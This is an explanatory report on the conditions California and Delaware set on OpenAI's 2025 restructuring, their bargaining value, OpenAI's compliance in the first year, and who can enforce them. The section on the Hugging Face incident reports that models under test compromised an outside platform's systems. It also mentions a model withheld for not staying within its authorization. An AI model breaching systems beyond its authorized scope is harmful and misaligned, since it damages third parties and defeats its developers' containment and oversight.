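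OpenAI also had leverage. Its executives had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Altman later said he had promised Bonta in mid-October that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and California signed two weeks later. The officials had settled most of the terms before the formal process began.

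### What the California memorandum requires

In a memorandum dated 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the recapitalization. Most of the memorandum's 28 clauses are commitments by OpenAI, and the rest are legal terms.

Under clause 2, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds its governance stock, Class N Common Stock. (Anthropic's Class N shares are unrelated.) Directors can be removed by the nonprofit or by a two-thirds vote of shareholders. However, the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's power is not permanent, because its own board may give up the Class N stock.

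Clause 7 protects this arrangement by requiring the company to get the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N stock, or weaken the rights attached to that stock. The company also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for some shares issued to make acquisitions. Without this last requirement, managers or investors could have used a new share class to outvote the nonprofit while leaving its rights formally intact.

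The attorney general has no veto, but clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period starts only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and under clause 20 OpenAI pays for any experts the state needs to review the transaction. To block one of these changes, the attorney general would have to persuade OpenAI or a judge before the nonprofit consented. The notice gives the state another chance to bargain, which most outsiders don't have after a deal closes.

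Clause 8 is the largest change from the May plan. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI had to write this rule into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The rule addresses part of Not for Private Gain's objection in May to the balancing duty.

However, the rule covers only safety and security. Not for Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule leaves out other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. This gap also matters for the concentration of power, because directors choosing which customers or governments get the most capable systems may weigh profit as usual unless they treat the choice as a question of safety or security.

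Clauses 9 to 11 keep the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the nonprofit and require a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when the deal closed.

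The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, so the officials kept an existing power from passing to the company rather than creating a new one. It is unclear how far the right reaches inside the company. Clause 9 covers the development of models as well as their deployment, which suggests that the committee has some say over systems OpenAI never releases, but the memorandum expressly lets it halt only releases.

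**Who sits on the boards.** Clause 14 requires that, within a year, a second director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer provides this training together with outside lawyers.

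Under clause 17, the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations. Under clause 18, members of the nonprofit's mission committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff at least four times a year. Before this, the state could investigate OpenAI but had no regular schedule for questioning it.

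The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, and under clause 24 disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no expiry date and, under clause 27, ends only if both sides consent in writing. California's decision not to object also depends on OpenAI having told the truth and left out nothing material.

Clause 1 keeps both headquarters in California, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta named the commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. This fits the suspicion that elected officials value local benefits, but it does not establish that Bonta gave up anything on governance to get them.

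### What Delaware added

Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day. Its terms are close to California's, and Not for Private Gain's notes match most of the statement's paragraphs to clauses in the memorandum. California's agreement includes every commitment listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Delaware mainly contributed legal authority and financial expertise. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so Jennings could claim to act for everyone. She would have kept her authority even if OpenAI had moved its offices out of California. She also wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology, and she had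 a bank to check the price. The resulting terms on technology are in California's clause 13. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what models, research or staff the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company must provide them free.

### What outsiders did not get

The restructuring ended the profit caps. In return, the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold.

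Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total that the company eventually pays its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received V − C once V passed C. It now receives 0.26 × V, leaving aside the warrant, its small earlier stake and any dilution by new shares. The caps would have been better for it when

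V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > 1.35 × C

OpenAI never published C. With an invented figure of $1 trillion, the comparison looks like this:

| Total paid to owners (V) | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

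The restructuring leaves the nonprofit richer if OpenAI does fairly well but much poorer if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. OpenAI's own account of what AGI could do makes the last row more plausible than it looks. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value a successful OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps. The warrant narrows the gap. At a valuation of $5 trillion, it could bring the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report Lovely cites. But *Not for Private Gain* points out that rewarding the nonprofit for tenfold growth also gives it a reason to favour speed, even though its safety committee is supposed to be able to slow the company down.

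Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thought the December plan would have been far worse, but he would not call the final plan fair. He compared the result to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. He also argued that control of a company alone is worth 20% to 40% of its value, so the nonprofit deserved about that much, not counting its lost profits.

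The Foundation's and the company's boards could still overlap, and at closing Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI defends this in *Our structure* as a way to avoid fragmented governance and keep the mission and commercial success together. That is reasonable for a business, but the nonprofit is supposed to step in when the two conflict.

Even the promised independent majority is open to doubt. Clause 15 lets the board itself decide which directors qualify as independent, and Lovely counted four of the company's eight who might not. One was Altman, an employee, and the other three ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to benefit from its work. If none of the four qualified, only half the board would be independent.

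Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful. He noted that directors who sit on both boards still owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit, so the attorneys general can intervene if directors neglect that duty. But someone would have to find out whether a director made a decision for the nonprofit or the company, and why, which is difficult when the same people attend both boards' meetings.

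The attorneys general answered their critics mostly by promising to keep watching. Bonta said he would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's mission and on safety, and Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was willing to go to court. Neither addressed the objection about overlapping boards in those statements. On the financial terms, California relied in clause 22 on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view. Lovely's legal sources thought the law set a higher standard, requiring OpenAI to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission better than leaving things as they were. The attorneys general applied a test that OpenAI could pass by paying enough and keeping the nonprofit in charge, and because they settled, no court decided which test was right.

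### How much the deadline was worth

The investors' terms give a rough value for L in the bargaining inequality, under which a company accepts a condition when c < p × L. Here c is the cost of the condition, p is the states' chance of success, and L is the company's loss if they succeed. If the states had blocked the restructuring, OpenAI could have lost $20 billion from SoftBank and owed $6.6 billion in refunds to its 2024 investors, so L was about $26.6 billion before interest. The directors should accept a condition that would cost a hypothetical $2 billion if they think the states have more than about an 8% chance of success. For a $10 billion condition, that chance would have to be above about 38%.

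A court order delaying the transaction past early 2026 would have cost OpenAI the SoftBank money, even if the states had eventually lost the case. The attorneys general had no deadline of their own, so the threat of delay strengthened their bargaining position.

Accepting a demand to keep the profit caps, by contrast, would almost certainly have broken SoftBank's condition, so the cost of accepting, c, would have been at least $20 billion. OpenAI would have refused unless it thought the states had more than a 75% chance of winning. If the 2024 investors had then demanded refunds as well, accepting would have cost as much as losing, and OpenAI might as well have fought. The investors' contracts therefore explain much of why OpenAI conceded on control and safety, which its investors could accept, but not on the caps.

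The $26.6 billion figure is probably too high, however, because investors can waive their own deadlines. In March, SoftBank had agreed to buy at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money, or $300 billion after it. By October, investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records a $22.5 billion investment on 26 December. At the October valuation, the shares it bought were worth roughly $37 billion. An investor getting such a discount has a strong reason to extend a deadline by a few months. OpenAI might also have raised the conditional $20 billion from other investors by selling 4% of the company instead of nearly 7%, although the $500 billion valuation may have assumed that the restructuring would go through.

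Lovely doubted that OpenAI needed the restructuring to keep raising money, and Zingales argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment did little to deter investors. If they are right, OpenAI had less to lose from a refusal, which gave the officials less bargaining power than the contracts suggest, but the officials could also have pressed harder without ruining the company. They may have been reluctant to try. Bonta and Jennings are elected, and losing a lawsuit against one of the country's most valuable companies, or winning one that frightened the stock market, would have hurt either of them politically.

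### How much of the result the attorneys general caused

The attorneys general almost certainly caused the terms that first appeared during their review, for which the evidence is strongest. Under OpenAI's May letter, directors would balance shareholders' interests against the mission in every decision, but by October they could not do so on safety and security. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes because of its talks with the two offices. OpenAI must also meet a state attorney general every quarter and give notice before its controlling shareholder surrenders its rights. Other developers that are public benefit corporations have neither duty, and nobody has offered a reason why OpenAI would have volunteered for either.

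Campaigners also influenced the outcome. They had asked for the mission to override profit in all decisions, and the officials obtained this for decisions about safety and security. The campaigners' letters and petition gave the officials legal arguments and made it harder to approve the December plan quietly, though they could not block it. Public anger over the deaths linked to ChatGPT probably strengthened the officials' bargaining position on safety in September, though the company had other reasons to respond to that anger.

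It is less certain that the attorneys general caused the May reversal. Delaware attributes it to their "engagement and prompting", and OpenAI's account is similar, but both have an interest in saying so. Officials benefit from the credit, and OpenAI needed their approval. Two other pressures could have pushed OpenAI towards keeping the nonprofit in control without any help from the states. In February, OpenAI was reportedly considering a defence against a takeover by Musk, and in spring 2025 Musk's lawsuit still threatened to stop the restructuring. In May 2026 a jury rejected the lawsuit as too late, according to PBS.

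Still, a defence against takeovers required only that the nonprofit have votes, not vetoes over the mission or an enforceable promise to a state. Musk's suit could succeed only if the court accepted that he had the right to bring it, while nobody doubted that the attorneys general had that right. Most likely, the attorneys general were the main reason OpenAI abandoned the December plan when it did, and OpenAI conceded easily because the change also suited management and did not put off investors.

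The SSC's powers are a smaller achievement for the attorneys general than they appear. OpenAI's board had already granted those powers, including the power to halt a release, in September 2024, before the December plan and Delaware's review. The officials did add a meaningful protection by stopping the company from absorbing the committee or changing its authority without telling them.

The Foundation's 26% is the hardest result to attribute. In January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly considering a stake worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation. At a $500 billion valuation, the same percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. OpenAI's growth could therefore explain most of the rise to $130 billion, while a better bargain accounts for between $35 billion and $85 billion. Delaware's bankers were examining the price during those months, but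 Musk's $97.4 billion bid had also made a $30 billion stake much harder to defend as fair, although OpenAI called the bid a sham. Microsoft, which could also block the restructuring, was negotiating its own share at the same time, and every percentage point that went to the Foundation had to come from Microsoft, the employees or the other investors.

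## What OpenAI did with the conditions in the first year

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general could no longer withhold approval after that, so the following year is the best available test of whether developers keep to such conditions once a deal closes.

In September 2026 Not for Private Gain published a review that judged 20 of OpenAI's commitments one by one:

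| Verdict | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the nonprofit's power over directors; unchanged mission; published Charter; the SSC's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets kept in California; the nonprofit's approval of major changes; the SSC's status and approval right; its chair's separate role; meetings with the attorney general; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
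| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent board committees and a conflict-of-interest policy |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual mission report |

The reviewers presumed that OpenAI had met eight of the terms, the largest group. They saw no sign of a breach but mostly had no way to check. Four of the five confirmed terms only required OpenAI to leave something as it was, such as its headquarters or its published Charter. These four will burden the company only if it wants to make a change they restrict.

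### The committee that can halt a release

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had made two formal requests to delay a model. He said the committee had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for answers had delayed the model.

The public does not know which models these were, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The committee had been able to halt a release since September 2024, so one or both requests could date from the year before the attorneys general's terms took effect.

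Accounts also differ on how the power works. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch story. Stokel-Walker describes a procedure in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough, and the committee can intervene. If the committee has to step in, rather than approve every release, a model goes out unless a few part-time directors notice a problem in time. The contract that gives the committee its approval right would show which account is right, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

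### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

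Not for Private Gain cited the incident when it rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The evidence may not support even that cautious rating. The rule limits the reasons directors may consider, and an accident does not prove that they considered the wrong ones. Nothing public indicates that any director took part in the decisions about the test. Employees appear to have made the important decisions, and directors can comply with the rule without knowing about them.

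The SSC is supposed to close that gap by overseeing how the company develops models as well as how it releases them. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models, or whether it had any say in restarting the tests in early July. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

The models were also unreleased, so the incident fell where the committee's authority is least clear.

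OpenAI did change its behaviour afterwards. In August it paused some training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems, and it published a technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI later disclosed several other safety incidents. Any company might have done the same after such an embarrassment, so these steps are weak evidence that the conditions worked.

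### Safety promises the agreements do not cover

None of the 20 terms requires OpenAI to keep its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release. OpenAI could therefore publish the weaker Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 without breaching its agreements with the states. The newer document omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" level of capability in cyberattacks, AI research, or biology and chemistry.

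OpenAI had a model at that level a few months later. Astra is the first model the company has rated critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. OpenAI had meant to add safeguards for critical models to its Preparedness Framework before any model got that far, but it had not done so when it gave Astra the rating. Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising its precautions, but credited it with promising in August to revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

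The framework also dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. It does not reflect the SSC's place on the nonprofit's board or the committee's power to stop a release, so an employee who followed it would not learn that the committee can overrule the chief executive.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its written safety commitments and thereby violating California's SB 53. In February 2026, the group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The company said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. In September, the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised,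 including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Neither dispute concerns the restructuring agreements, but the February one shows that the effect of a promise depends heavily on who interprets it. OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it, but needs California's consent to change the memorandum. However, OpenAI has never said publicly what it thinks "safety and security" covers in the memorandum.

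In late September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

It is not publicly known whether the SSC played any part in the decision. If it insisted on the decision, this would be the best evidence so far that the conditions restrain the company. If management acted alone, the decision shows something about OpenAI's caution that autumn, when California was already investigating it, but almost nothing about the conditions. Altman is not known to have objected, so even if the SSC did insist, the decision would not show what happens when he does object.

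### A second independent director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to give the nonprofit a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July it instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. Both men's companies are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

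On 9 September, more than six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked on testing AI models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

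The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director but did not require a critic, so OpenAI did more than it had to by appointing one. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement, and that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

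Christiano's seat existed because the attorneys general had demanded it. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as looking like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing supports this as a partial explanation, since the uproar may be why OpenAI chose Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation credited the attorneys general's reviews with strengthening its governance, and said its board was better for having people who challenge prevailing assumptions.

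Christiano's influence will depend mostly on the committee, because the nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote him and Kolter on anything the Foundation's full board decides, including whether to dismiss a company director. He still works for the government, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything else that concerns OpenAI.

Another term requires a majority of the company's own directors to be independent. When Not for Private Gain examined the company's nine directors in September, only Altman was an employee, so eight were independent if the definition excludes only employees. But it found that six of the nine, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer. If such ties disqualify a director,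 only three of the nine were independent. OpenAI has not said which directors it counts as independent.

### Who does the overseeing

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need staff to read the company's test results and ask it difficult questions. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead its grants on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen to lead those on the life sciences. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive, and Not for Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

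Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It is reasonable for the company to do the research, because it has the models and most of the specialists. But a committee with no staff learns mainly what the company's employees decide to tell it, and in June those employees judged that a serious warning sign didn't require them to stop a test.

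OpenAI may nevertheless be keeping its promise on staffing, because the nonprofit's board decides what the nonprofit needs. If the board never asks for oversight staff, the company does not have to provide any. Nine of the board's members are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### The annual report and what outsiders cannot see

The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress toward the mission "at least annually". The natural reading is that the first report was due a year after closing, around late October 2026, though the memorandum names no date and OpenAI could argue for a later one. The report had not appeared when Not for Private Gain published its review in September, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

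The reviewers had asked OpenAI to explain in the report, among other things, when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how the company told it about safety incidents. They also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The answer would show whether OpenAI treats supplying AI to a military as a safety decision, which the committee can approve or refuse.

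Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. She thought the agreements offered more protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that the prospect of profits could sway directors who sit on both boards. The minutes of the two boards' meetings would be the obvious way to check, but they are private.

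In November, OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it falls short of the pledge, but praised the choice of groups and noted that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. The groups may learn a good deal about the models, but their assignments do not cover whether the nonprofit's directors are using their powers.

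### Two reviews of the same year

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published about six weeks after the September review, is much harsher. It grades OpenAI by subject instead of by clause, and credits the company only with meeting the bare minimum on the boards. Its authors were not neutral, having written to Bonta in May to argue that the board structure could not preserve independent oversight. Not for Private Gain was not neutral either, but its favourable verdicts are more convincing because it had campaigned against the original restructuring.

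The two reviews reach the same conclusion about the overlapping boards, and both express doubt that the SSC has enough support, but they disagree about the mission. The *Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, while the September review rates the company compliant because the mission has not changed since. Both can be right, because the term protects the mission as it stood when the deal closed and doesn't cover words OpenAI had dropped by then.

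The *Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but the closures it describes span roughly two years, so some came before the agreements. Closing a team does not in itself breach any of the 20 terms, though it may leave the SSC with less evidence.

The harsher review is more useful on conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The agreements require a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not published its details, so outsiders can't tell whether the Cerebras contract complied with it.

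The reviewers draw different lessons from similar facts. The *Report Card* concludes that the year proved nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission before profit. Not for Private Gain thinks the incidents of 2026 made the remaining safeguards more important, and it found Kolter's testimony encouraging. The evidence fits the second reading somewhat better, because a nonprofit that existed only on paper would not have delayed any models. But the public knows less about those delays than about any other part of the record.

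### What state officials did

Both attorneys general had promised to keep watching OpenAI after the deal closed. California officials meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders for this purpose, but neither side has published how often they meet or what they discuss.

In May 2026 the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The coalition argued that the deal was further evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Bonta's office is not known to have opened a case about the contract, but in early September it announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. That is the most significant public step either attorney general has taken since closing, and Jennings does not appear to have announced anything similar. That investigation could lead to a claim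 under SB 53 as easily as under the memorandum, and Bonta has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaching any of its 20 commitments.

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general began a much larger investigation into how OpenAI treats its users, which has little to do with the restructuring. It began days after the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York served a subpoena on 12 June for documents on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, health and consumer data, and its treatment of children and older people. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

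These are consumer protection questions, which states can put to any company, whether or not it began as a charity. The 42 states could prevail on all of them without changing who controls OpenAI. The questions overlap with the agreements only on the promise to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI partially compliant with that promise because the company had introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers but still faced lawsuits, including one from Florida's attorney general, over whether such measures were adequate.

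## Who can enforce a condition once the deal has closed

In the year after OpenAI's recapitalization, nobody is known to have sued the company for breaking its agreements with California and Delaware. OpenAI may have kept its promises, or anyone who suspected a breach may have been unable to prove it or had little to gain from trying.

### What changes at closing

Once a deal closes, delay hurts the official instead of the company, because the official can no longer hold back something the company wants. The company carries on with its business while the official looks for a breach, proves it in court and asks for a penalty.

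Let K be what it costs the company to keep a condition. Let d be the chance that someone with the power to act learns of a breach, e the chance that this person then sues and wins, and F what the company loses if that happens. A company that looks only at expected cost will keep the condition when

K < d × e × F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety committee would delay a model for two months if it saw a worrying test result, and that the delay would cost $400 million in sales. Managers consider hiding the result from the committee. They think there is a 25% chance that the attorney general will find out and, if he does, a 40% chance that he will sue and win. The chance of punishment is therefore 10%, so the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion for disclosure to be cheaper than hiding the result. If an independent monitor could read the test results, the chance that the attorney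 general finds out might rise to 80%. The chance of punishment would then be 32%, and a penalty just over $1.25 billion would be enough.

Often the court's only remedy is to order the company to do what it promised. In that case F is roughly equal to K, and because d × e is always less than 1, a purely selfish company would break the condition however likely it was to get caught. A company that disobeys the order can face mounting fines for contempt, but those fines don't penalize the original breach.

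F also includes losses that no court imposes, such as employees resigning in protest or officials remembering the breach when the company next needs something from them. OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing, so these losses may matter more to it now than any fine.

Deterring breaches with fines matters less for structural conditions, because some actions that breach them have no legal effect. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the nonprofit's written approval before the company creates most kinds of new voting shares. If managers issued such shares without that approval, a Delaware court could declare the shares void.

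### Who may sue, and for what

| Who may sue | Where | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| A state attorney general, under charity law or the California memorandum | State courts; the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes under the memorandum | Orders to comply, repayment of losses to the charity and, in serious cases, removal of its directors |
| Stockholders of a public benefit corporation who own enough shares | Usually the Delaware Court of Chancery | Orders that stop or undo a decision; seldom money from directors |
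| A donor with a special interest in how a charity uses the gift | State or federal court | Orders, and money for the charity |
| A federal agency, under a consent order or a mitigation agreement | Federal court, although CFIUS can impose a fine without suing first | Fines, stricter conditions and, in some cases, a forced sale |

### The attorneys general

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) expressly reserves all of the state's rights, so the attorney general can still sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission, even if they have complied with the memorandum. He has ten years to bring such a case under California law.

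The memorandum adds specific promises but no penalty for breaking them. Because it is a contract, not a court order, the state would have to sue, prove a breach and win an order before it could ask a judge to punish disobedience.

The attorney general and the nonprofit are the only parties to the contract, although many of its clauses describe what the company will do. If the company stopped publishing its mission report, for example, California might have to sue the nonprofit and ask the court to make the nonprofit use its control over the company's directors. The nonprofit would then need lawyers willing to oppose the company. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, and Not for Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has any counsel of its own.

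California could make a much bigger threat if it learned that OpenAI had concealed important facts during the review. It could try to challenge the recapitalization itself, because its decision not to object depended on accurate information. But investors have since put billions of dollars into the new company, and a judge would be reluctant to take apart a structure they had relied on. In terms of the inequality, F would be enormous but e would be tiny, since almost no official would seek this punishment and almost no judge would grant it. OpenAI's directors can therefore reasonably discount the threat.

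Cost is also an obstacle to enforcement. The state would have to fund its own investigation of a suspected breach, because the nonprofit pays for the state's outside experts only when they review a transaction that requires notice.

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, or about $5 million an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 12 minutes of that cash use. The law's whistleblower protections may do more to change the company's behaviour, because they make it more likely that an official hears about a breach.

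### Stockholders

Stockholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty far more easily once its shares are listed, because $2 million worth of shares is then enough to sue. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a small pension fund has been able to meet that threshold by itself.

Such a suit is hard to win because courts seldom overrule informed and disinterested directors, as the MPower case showed. Under Delaware law, owning the company's stock also does not by itself give a director a conflict when balancing these interests.

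Directors face little risk of having to pay damages themselves. Delaware law allows a company's charter to excuse them from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the statute for public benefit corporations, failing to balance profit and mission properly counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A director who wrongly put profit before the mission would therefore usually pay nothing, though a court could still stop the decision from taking effect.

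Stockholders also have little incentive to enforce the mission. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security, yet stockholders are the people best placed to sue if the directors break that rule. The OpenAI Foundation is the exception, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board whose decisions it would be challenging in court.

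A company can narrow this route further through its own documents, as SpaceX has done with a clause that sends shareholders' claims to arbitration.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promises by suing as a donor. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and sued in federal court in California in August 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached that trust and enriched themselves.

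Elon Musk's best opportunity came before OpenAI's restructuring closed. In November 2024 he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block it until trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she refused in March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win, but offered to hold a trial as early as that autumn. She also indicated that she would be inclined to stop OpenAI from escaping the nonprofit's control if his donations had created a trust (Fortune, 2025). The trial did not begin until late April 2026, six months after the restructuring closed.

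By then Musk had to ask for much more than a pause. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to sue to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. The court still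 wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. In a 2005 case, a California court let a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery sue over UCLA's failure to fill it with a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had a similar interest, even though he had given some of his money through intermediaries.

Musk's right to sue did not establish that OpenAI had promised him anything. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company. The judge left a jury to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

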